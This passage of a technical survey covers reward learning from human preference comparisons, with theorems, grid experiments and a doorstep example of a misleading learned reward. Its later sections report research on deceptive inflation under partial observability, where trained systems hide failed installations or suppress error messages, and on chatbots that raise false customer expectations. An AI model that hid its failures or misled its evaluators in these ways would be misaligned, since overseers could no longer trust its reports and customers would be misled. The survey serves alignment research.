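Partial return is bootstrapped return with V̂ set to zero, so an observer who allows for V̂ loses only some data if the judge doesn't look ahead. Assuming partial return when the judge does look ahead is a worse mistake. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and another a reward of 0.5, but the judge sees the first only on paths that end in a state worth 1 and the second only on paths that end in a state worth −1. She will prefer the first path by (0 + 1) − (0.5 − 1) = 1.5 units. If such pairs are common enough in his data, an observer who assumes partial return will rank the two actions in the wrong order, even if the judge's estimates of the future are perfectly accurate.

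### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy justify bootstrapped return by a theorem that connects two kinds of preference. One is between short paths, which a judge can express. The other is between lotteries over infinite futures, which nobody could put to her but which determine how the robot should behave. They assume two axioms:

- *Reward representation.* Some reward function r describes her preferences between infinite futures. She prefers the lottery with the higher expected return, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.
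- *Alignment.* She imagines that the future follows some policy and some transition model, which may be wrong. She prefers one path to another exactly when she prefers the infinite future that starts with the first path and continues as she imagines. In this imagined future, the long-run share of time in each state must not depend on where the robot starts.

The *Alignment Theorem* then has two parts. Some pair (r, V̂) describes all her comparisons through bootstrapped return. And in any pair that does so, r also describes her preferences between infinite futures. The proof goes roughly as follows:

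1. Take the reward from the first axiom and subtract its average per step in the future she imagines. Since that future forgets its start, the average is the same after every path. Subtracting it changes no comparison and keeps the infinite totals finite.
2. The total for a path and its continuation now splits into the adjusted rewards along the path and an amount that depends only on the last state. That is a bootstrapped return, which proves the first part.
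3. Suppose another pair (r′, V′) fits the same comparisons. Among paths that end in one chosen state, the values cancel. One-step paths then show that r and r′ agree about the best and worst combinations of state and action, so we can rescale both rewards to run from 0 to 1.
4. Suppose some combination now has a reward of 0.6 under r and 0.4 under r′. Compare a long path that repeats it with a long path that takes the best and the worst equally often, for an average of 0.5. The two rewards disagree about which path is better, which contradicts step 3. So r′ must be r multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, and neither change affects her preferences between infinite futures.

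The axioms exclude some ordinary judges. A judge who cares less about later rewards doesn't satisfy the first axiom. A judge who thinks that a single wrong step could wreck the robot for good doesn't satisfy the second, because in the future she imagines, the effect of that step never fades. The theorem also assumes that the judge's beliefs about how the world works are fixed, although someone who watches the robot bump into a wall should stop believing that the row wraps around. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling a judge who is uncertain about the transition model and learns from the paths she sees. They also assume that she sees every state on a path, although judges of real systems often can't.

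Step 4 uses paths that jump between states in any order, so the judge has to compare sequences the robot could never produce. If her choices follow the softmax rule, short paths are enough, but the observer must still choose the pairs carefully. If the robot's moves are deterministic and both paths in every pair start from the same square, he can't rule out potential shaping, because a change in V̂ can offset it.

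### Learning the reward and the value estimate together

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with a reward of 1 in the top right corner and none elsewhere. They simulated two judges with this reward. Both expected the robot to make progress towards the corner nine times in ten and to stay put otherwise, but one also believed that it could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side of the grid, and so put a high value on all the corners. Each judge compared random three-step paths, and the program fitted r and V̂ to that judge's choices.

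The program recovered the same reward from both judges. When the two paths in a pair never ended in the same square, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Multiplying one judge's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower, because differences in V̂ then outweighed differences in r. Making all the paths end in the same square largely solved this problem. The test conditions were favourable, because the simulated judges chose exactly as the program assumed.

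### Which model describes people

Knox and colleagues give an example of why people might not judge clips by partial return. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In another, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip includes a penalty, for the scrape, so the first has the higher partial return even though its car is about to crash.

They also prove that partial return can leave the reward ambiguous however many comparisons the observer has. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win or lose, losing gives a reward of −10, and refusing the gamble gives 0. A judge who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning first, refusing second and losing last, whether a win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if a win is worth 11. The observer could tell the difference if her choices were noisy. Noise doesn't help with another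 ambiguity, which arises when tasks can end early. If all the paths in the data have the same length, adding 2 to every reward changes no comparison. But in the row of squares, it would change the reward for each step from −1 to 1, and the robot would do best never to reach the treasure.

Regret avoids both problems. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which policies are optimal, even if the observer doesn't know the discount factor. The guarantee holds only in the environment where the judge made the comparisons, and it requires her to know the best action in every state.

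Knox and colleagues recruited participants online for a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, and both ended the game. Each move took away 1 point, or 2 on brick, while coins added a point and roadblocks took one away. Regret predicted the participants' comparisons better than partial return did, and the rewards learned using regret led to better driving.

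Later experiments support this. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rewards of similar games and asked them to compare short paths. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In four control groups, which the researchers did not steer towards any model, the regret model correctly predicted between 56% and 73% of comparisons and the partial return model between 49% and 60%. Regret did better in every group, by 7 to 15 percentage points.

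Most of this evidence doesn't favour regret over bootstrapped return, because the two models make identical predictions when each move has only one possible outcome, both paths start in the same square and the judge values states correctly. Another experiment used tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. It compared regret with a model that scores where the vehicle ended up, which is close to bootstrapped return with correct values. In the control group of ten people, the outcome model predicted 67.8% of comparisons and regret predicted 65.9%, a difference too small to settle whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

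### Teaching judges to follow a model

In three experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit a chosen model, rather than look for the model that fits people best. In the first, they showed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, which is possible only when the researchers already know the reward. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two scores, gave them practice with feedback, and then had them judge 50 pairs, either in the same game or in a new one about a spaceship. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

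The table shows how often the target model, without noise, predicted the judges' comparisons. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | Judges per group | Target: partial return | Target: regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
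| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |
| Different question | 9 | 54.8%, 65.2% | 69.9%, 68.7% |

Every method moved judges towards partial return, but only the first two moved them towards regret, perhaps because judges were already close to it. People who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate in the new game than those who had learned partial return, yet they agreed more often with what they had been taught. After training in a single game, the average agreement was 6.3 out of 7 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

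The groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people who misunderstood the game or didn't pay attention. They excluded 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 from each of the control and partial-return groups but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the people who remained may not have been comparable.

After training in the same game, people's choices closely matched the partial return model, but the rewards learned from their comparisons often led to poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity about adding a constant, since few of the randomly chosen pairs included a path that ended early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons that included such a path improved the results. In most of the other experiments, including those where people's choices changed only slightly, the influenced group's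 data led to good driving more often than the control group's.

### A robot that waits on the doorstep

If judges look ahead and the observer assumes that they don't, the learned reward includes some of the value of later states. This rewards the robot for making progress, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small amount of this value can produce the worst possible behaviour.

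The example has three states, which we can think of as a camp, a doorstep and a treasure. From the camp, each attempt to reach the doorstep succeeds one time in 15. Each step spent on the doorstep gives a reward of −1. From there the robot can stay or go in and collect the treasure, a reward of 20, after which it returns to camp. The goal is the highest average reward per step. A robot that always tries to move on spends most of its time trying to leave the camp and averages 1.12. A robot that stays on the doorstep averages −1, the lowest of any policy.

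| | Camp | Doorstep | Treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, relative to the camp | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Learned reward: 80% true reward, 20% value | 0 | 2.6 | 19.8 |

Under the learned reward, collecting the treasure whenever possible averages (2.6 + 19.8)/17 = 1.3 per step, because the robot spends one step in 17 on the doorstep and another at the treasure. Staying on the doorstep gives 2.6 per step, so the robot stays. It does so whenever value makes up more than about 13% of the mixture. If the treasure is worth 100 and attempts to leave the camp succeed one time in 100, that threshold falls to about 2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to this result if the treasure is valuable enough and the doorstep hard enough to reach.

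With standard methods, value can make up far more than a small share of the learned reward. Suppose a judge who chooses by bootstrapped return compares single steps from the same state. The reward of the starting state cancels, and her log-odds equal the difference in value between the two states the steps lead to. An observer who assumes partial return mistakes this for a difference in reward. If the comparisons connect all the states, the reward he learns is the value function plus a constant. With longer paths, he learns some mixture of reward and value.

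Potential shaping is harmless here, because the amount it adds on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it. Mistaking advantage for reward is also less dangerous. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. Marklund and colleagues note that exact advantages lead to the same optimal policies as the true reward, although learned approximations did badly in experiments on tasks that end.

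The theorem about small shares covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are ever an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect similar problems wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, a program learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but the learned reward rose as it climbed, and it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits. Cured patients leave, so the therapist might keep asking for one-minute abstentions, which its learned reward favours, and never build up to a cure.

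Estimating V̂ separately would remove the cause, but the estimate of r would also have to be accurate. In the example with a treasure worth 20, overestimating the doorstep's reward by 11% of the range between the lowest and highest rewards is enough to keep the robot there. An error of about that size remained in Marklund and Van Roy's simulation after 15,000 comparisons.

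## Judging from incomplete records: human feedback on an AI system's work

The judges in the grid experiments watched every step of each path, but someone who asks an AI system to install software may see only a log and have to guess the rest. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what an observer can learn from such a judge, and what goes wrong if the observer assumes the judge saw everything.

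In one example, the system has to install two software packages. Suppose the first always works and is worth 1 unit to the judge. The second works half the time, and success adds 5 units while failure takes away 1. If the second installation fails, the log always shows it. If it succeeds, the log shows it only when the system has switched on detailed output, which takes away 1 unit because the judge doesn't want to read it. If the log mentions only the first package, either the system installed the second one without detailed output or it never tried.

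The judge scores a log by the average return of the histories that could have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A trusting judge is 90% sure that a silent log means success, so she scores it 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. A suspicious judge thinks success is only 10% likely and scores it 1.5. The table shows the average results of the system's three options once it has installed the first package.

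| | True return | Trusting judge's score | Suspicious judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Try the second package quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Try it with detailed output | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A quiet attempt would serve both judges best. But a system trained on the trusting judge's comparisons learns to stop, because the log would show a failure but not idleness. A system trained on the suspicious judge's comparisons learns to produce output she would rather not have.

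### Looking better and paying to look good

Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*. The judge overestimates the system's work by more than she would if the system behaved optimally, and the system gets a higher score. Their definition doesn't require intent. In the second failure, *overjustification*, the judge underestimates the work by less than she would if the system behaved optimally, but the work is worse. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much she did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

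They prove that one or both of these failures must occur whenever training on scores leads the system away from the best behaviour. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average score minus the average true return equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The trained policy has a higher average score and a lower average return than the best policy, so this difference is larger, which means that overestimation has gone up, underestimation has gone down, or both. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a log that depends only on what happened, with no random errors.

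Neither failure would occur if the judge knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly. If the system always stopped after the first package, she would know that a log showing nothing about a second package meant there was none, and she would give it a score of 1. The failures occur because her beliefs about the system stay the same while training changes its behaviour.

### What comparisons of logs determine

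Write τ for a full history, o for the log it produces, G(τ) for the return and B(τ|o) for the probability that the judge gives to τ after reading o. Her score is

S(o) = Σ B(τ|o) G(τ),

where the sum runs over histories. If she chooses between logs by the softmax rule, unlimited comparisons fix S up to a constant. If she saw everything, S would be G itself, and the observer would know enough to find the best policy. Otherwise he knows only averages of G.

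Lang and colleagues prove that another return function fits all her comparisons exactly when it equals G plus a constant plus some function D with two properties:

- some reward function could produce D as its return;
- Σ B(τ|o) D(τ) = 0 for every log o.

They call the set of all such D the *ambiguity*. Unlike potential shaping, a function D in this set can change which policy is best, because it can raise the return of one history and lower that of another.

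### A case with one answer

In the example with two packages, only the silent log has two explanations, "stopped" and "installed quietly". The condition on D would be too weak if D could be any function. The observer could then add 9 to the return for stopping and subtract 1 from the return for a quiet success without changing the trusting judge's score for the silent log, since 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.

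But returns are sums of rewards, and the observer can infer those rewards from the other logs. Relative to a system that does nothing, the judge gives −1 to one that tries the second package straight away and fails, and 0 to one that installs the first package and then fails with the second. Installing the first package must therefore be worth 1, so stopping after it also has a return of 1. The only unknown left is x, the return for a quiet success. The observer solves 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x = 5.5 and gets x = 6, which is correct.

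He can do this only because he knows that the judge is 90% sure. From her score alone, he can learn only that a silent log is worth 4.5 units more than the first package alone. This difference is her probability of success multiplied by the value of the second package. A probability of 0.9 and a value of 5 fit, but so do a probability of 0.5 and a value of 9, so probability and utility are as hard to separate here as they were for the emergency doctor. An observer who believed the second pair would have the system try the installation whenever its chance of success was above one in ten, though the judge would want it to try only above one in six.

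Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. An observer who assumed 88% instead of 90% would value the second package at 5.11 instead of 5. But the constant of proportionality can be large. If the judge thought success only 2% likely and the observer assumed 1%, the observer would infer twice the true value.

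### A case with several answers

In their other example, the system can also suppress error messages. The log then still shows a successful installation, but it shows nothing if the installation fails. Suppose a success has a return of 11 whether or not errors are suppressed, while a failure has a return of −4 if the errors are shown and −5 if they are suppressed. The second installation again works half the time, so the judge would be better off if the system left errors visible, which gives an average return of 3.5 rather than 3.

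When she reads that the installation succeeded, she can't tell whether the system suppressed errors. Suppose she thinks both possibilities are equally likely. Her score is 11, which is also the average of 1 for an open success and 21 for one with errors suppressed. The other logs give no evidence about either number separately. If the observer infers 1 and 21, he will conclude that suppressing errors averages 8 and working openly averages −1.5. The trained system will then hide its failures, even though he modelled the judge's beliefs correctly. She could rule this out by comparing a few successful runs in which she also saw which commands the system had used.

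The penalty for a hidden failure can also be ambiguous. An empty log and a log that shows only the first installation may both conceal a failure. If the judge thinks a hidden failure is equally likely in both cases, her two scores give the observer the same equation. But if she thinks one is 50% likely with the empty log and 80% likely with the other, the observer can infer the penalty from the difference between her scores. The second log then helps in the same way as watching an agent in a second environment.

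Lang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated judges, using exact choice probabilities for all pairs of histories. A program that knew the judge's beliefs learned the best behaviour in three of four settings, while one that assumed the judge saw everything learned it in none. The program that knew the judge's beliefs failed in one of the two settings where the system could suppress errors, and they attribute its success in the other to luck, since the ambiguity remained. They also construct a case in which some rewards that fit the comparisons lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the judge's limited view would.

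### Beliefs about features

Nobody who reads a log has a probability in mind for every possible history of the computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that the judge thinks about a limited number of *features*, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security flaw. Each history has true feature strengths f(τ), and each observation gives the judge a belief e(o) about those strengths. With a weight wᵢ for each feature,

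G(τ) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(τ) and S(o) = Σ wᵢ eᵢ(o).

They assume for simplicity that the judge can report S directly. The observer looks for weights that reproduce the judge's scores, then applies those weights to the true features.

In one of their examples, a judge scores four pieces of code. The table shows the features she believes each piece has, and it also includes a fifth piece that she sees later.

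| | Security flaw | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Code 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Code 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Code 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Code 5, added later | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Code 4 has a security flaw, but she missed it. Her first four scores determine the weights she gives to the last three features, but not the weight she gives to security flaws, because she never believed she was looking at one. From those four scores, an observer could infer that she likes security flaws. The fifth score determines the missing weight, which is the difference between her scores for code 5 and code 4. The observer can work this out even though she still hasn't noticed the flaw in code 4, as long as the observer knows that she missed it.

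Lang and Forré call a human evaluator's belief model *complete* if any change of weights that preserves all her scores also preserves all the returns. This holds whenever the true features of every possible history are a weighted sum of the features she believes are present for some of the observations. In practice, she has to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time.

### A model that covers the judge's beliefs

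The observer rarely knows the judge's features, let alone her beliefs about them. Lang and Forré show that he can use a different model, with features of its own, if it *covers* hers. His model covers hers if, for every set of weights allowed in hers, some set allowed in his gives the same return for every history and the same score for every observation. If his model is also complete, any weights in it that reproduce her scores give the correct returns.

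The two requirements can conflict, because a more flexible model is more likely to cover the judge's but has at least as much ambiguity as a less flexible one.

The example is a two-by-two grid with a fixed button and a movable hand that starts diagonally opposite it. The hand can move or press on each of three turns, and the judge wants it to press while it is on the button. She watches from below, so she sees which column the hand and the button are in but not which row. She sees when the hand presses, but not when it moves within a column. She doesn't care about the scene's orientation, so she distinguishes only three arrangements: the hand is on the button, next to it, or diagonally across from it.

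The observer's model has all sixteen combinations of positions. He knows that only pressing can matter to her. He also requires the reward to stay the same when the grid is rotated or reflected. His model then covers hers, and her scores determine the reward step by step:

1. If the hand presses at once, it must be diagonally across from the button. Her score gives the reward for pressing there.
2. If it presses after one invisible move, it may still be diagonally across or may now be next to the button. The first reward is known, so her score gives the second.
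3. If it makes an invisible move, then crosses into the button's column and presses, it is either on the button or next to it. Her score gives the last reward.

Without the symmetry requirement, the model still covers hers but is no longer complete. The observer could add 1 to the reward for pressing in one position beside the button and subtract 1 for the same position with the grid turned upside down. The two positions look the same from below and she thinks they are equally likely, so none of her scores would change.

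For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest taking the internal activations of a large neural network as the features. Such a model covers the judge's model if a single linear map turns the activations into her features, both for what happened and for what she believes happened. This map must exist, but the observer doesn't need to find it. Researchers have found that language models represent many human concepts linearly, which lends some support to the first half of this condition.

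The second half is more speculative, because the network has to miss what the judge misses. This is easiest when the information is absent from the record. The observer can then fit the weights to the network's activations on the log the judge read, and afterwards apply them to its activations on the full history. Ordinary training on human feedback shows the program the full history from the start, although the judge's scores are about the log. If the judge has all the information but lacks the skill to interpret it, Lang and Forré suggest asking the network to read like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They leave testing these ideas to future work.

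### Showing the judge what happened next

Another response is to show the judge more. A judge who considers future outcomes must estimate them, and an AI system that talks to her can change her estimate. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise customers. If customers rate the advice as soon as the conversation ends, training rewards the chatbot for making them expect a good purchase, whether or not the product suits them.

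In Liang and colleagues' method, the customer decides what to buy, and rates the chatbot's advice only after a language model has simulated the outcome. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so raising false hopes doesn't earn the chatbot a better rating.

The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons in which another language model played the customer. The chatbot knew the features of three products, and the customer needed a particular one, such as a television with 8K resolution. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one set of simulations, training on immediate feedback produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Training on feedback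 given after the simulated outcome lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the utility to 0.18. When the small model that served as the chatbot also simulated the outcomes, the utility was still 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

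| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so customer satisfaction alone would have given no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The experiment shows that the trained chatbots treat real people differently. It is weaker evidence about human feedback as a training signal, because the feedback used in training came from a language model. The participants were also assigned requirements and chose from a short list of questions with prepared answers.

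The method assumes that the important consequences appear soon enough for the judge to see them. Liang and colleagues prove that if the judge sees N steps of the outcome, later events can change the difference between two returns by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 3.1 times the range after ten steps and 0.05 times after fifty. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when one event leads to another over a long period.

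The consequences must also reveal what the judge cares about. If she could see whether the software ran the next day, she would discover a failed installation that the log had hidden. But she still couldn't tell whether the system had suppressed error messages during a successful installation, so the ambiguity between the pairs (11, 11) and (1, 21) would remain.

### When the observer has to infer the beliefs

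So far the observer has known the full history, and only the judge has had an incomplete view. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers an observer who can't see the states either. He has records of actions and observations, along with comparisons between pairs of runs. He estimates the transition and observation models from the records, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a belief about the state at each step of each run. Finally, he fits a reward to the comparisons, using those beliefs in place of the states.

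His estimated model is slightly wrong, and the error enters again at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci show when it stays under control. Let κ_P measure how much the probabilities of the next state overlap for any two present states, and κ_O how much the probabilities of the observations overlap for any two states. Each is 1 if the probabilities are the same and 0 if, for some pair of states, they don't overlap at all. If

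α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O)

is less than 1, the expected error in the belief never exceeds c/(1 − α), however long the run. Here c is a bound on the error that a single step adds, and it is proportional to the errors in the model's parameters. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_O = 0.4, α is 0.56, so the accumulated error is at most 2.3 times c.

This condition requires the influence of past states to fade quickly. If observations identify the state almost perfectly, κ_P has to be above about 0.75. The tiger example is far from meeting the condition. The tiger stays behind the same door while the agent listens, so κ_P is zero, and with hearing that is 85% accurate, α is 3.1. The bound then doesn't limit how far the observer's calculated beliefs might drift. Zolnouri and Cayci describe their condition as sufficient, so the beliefs may still be accurate in some cases that don't meet it.

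The error in the inferred reward has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as the observer collects more. The second comes from his inaccurate beliefs, and more comparisons don't reduce it. For that he needs a better model of the world, which Zolnouri and Cayci show he can get from more recorded runs if his first model is already close to the truth. The third is a small bias from a correction that keeps the reward estimate stable when the comparisons barely distinguish some features.

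They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the judge has rational expectations about transitions and observations. That rules out the trusting and the suspicious reader of logs, whose beliefs didn't match what the system did. The part of the argument about comparisons depends only on how close the observer's calculated beliefs are to the beliefs behind the judge's choices, so it should also work for a mistaken judge if the observer could reproduce her mistakes closely enough. Better records of the environment would make his beliefs more accurate, which would not help him reproduce her mistakes.
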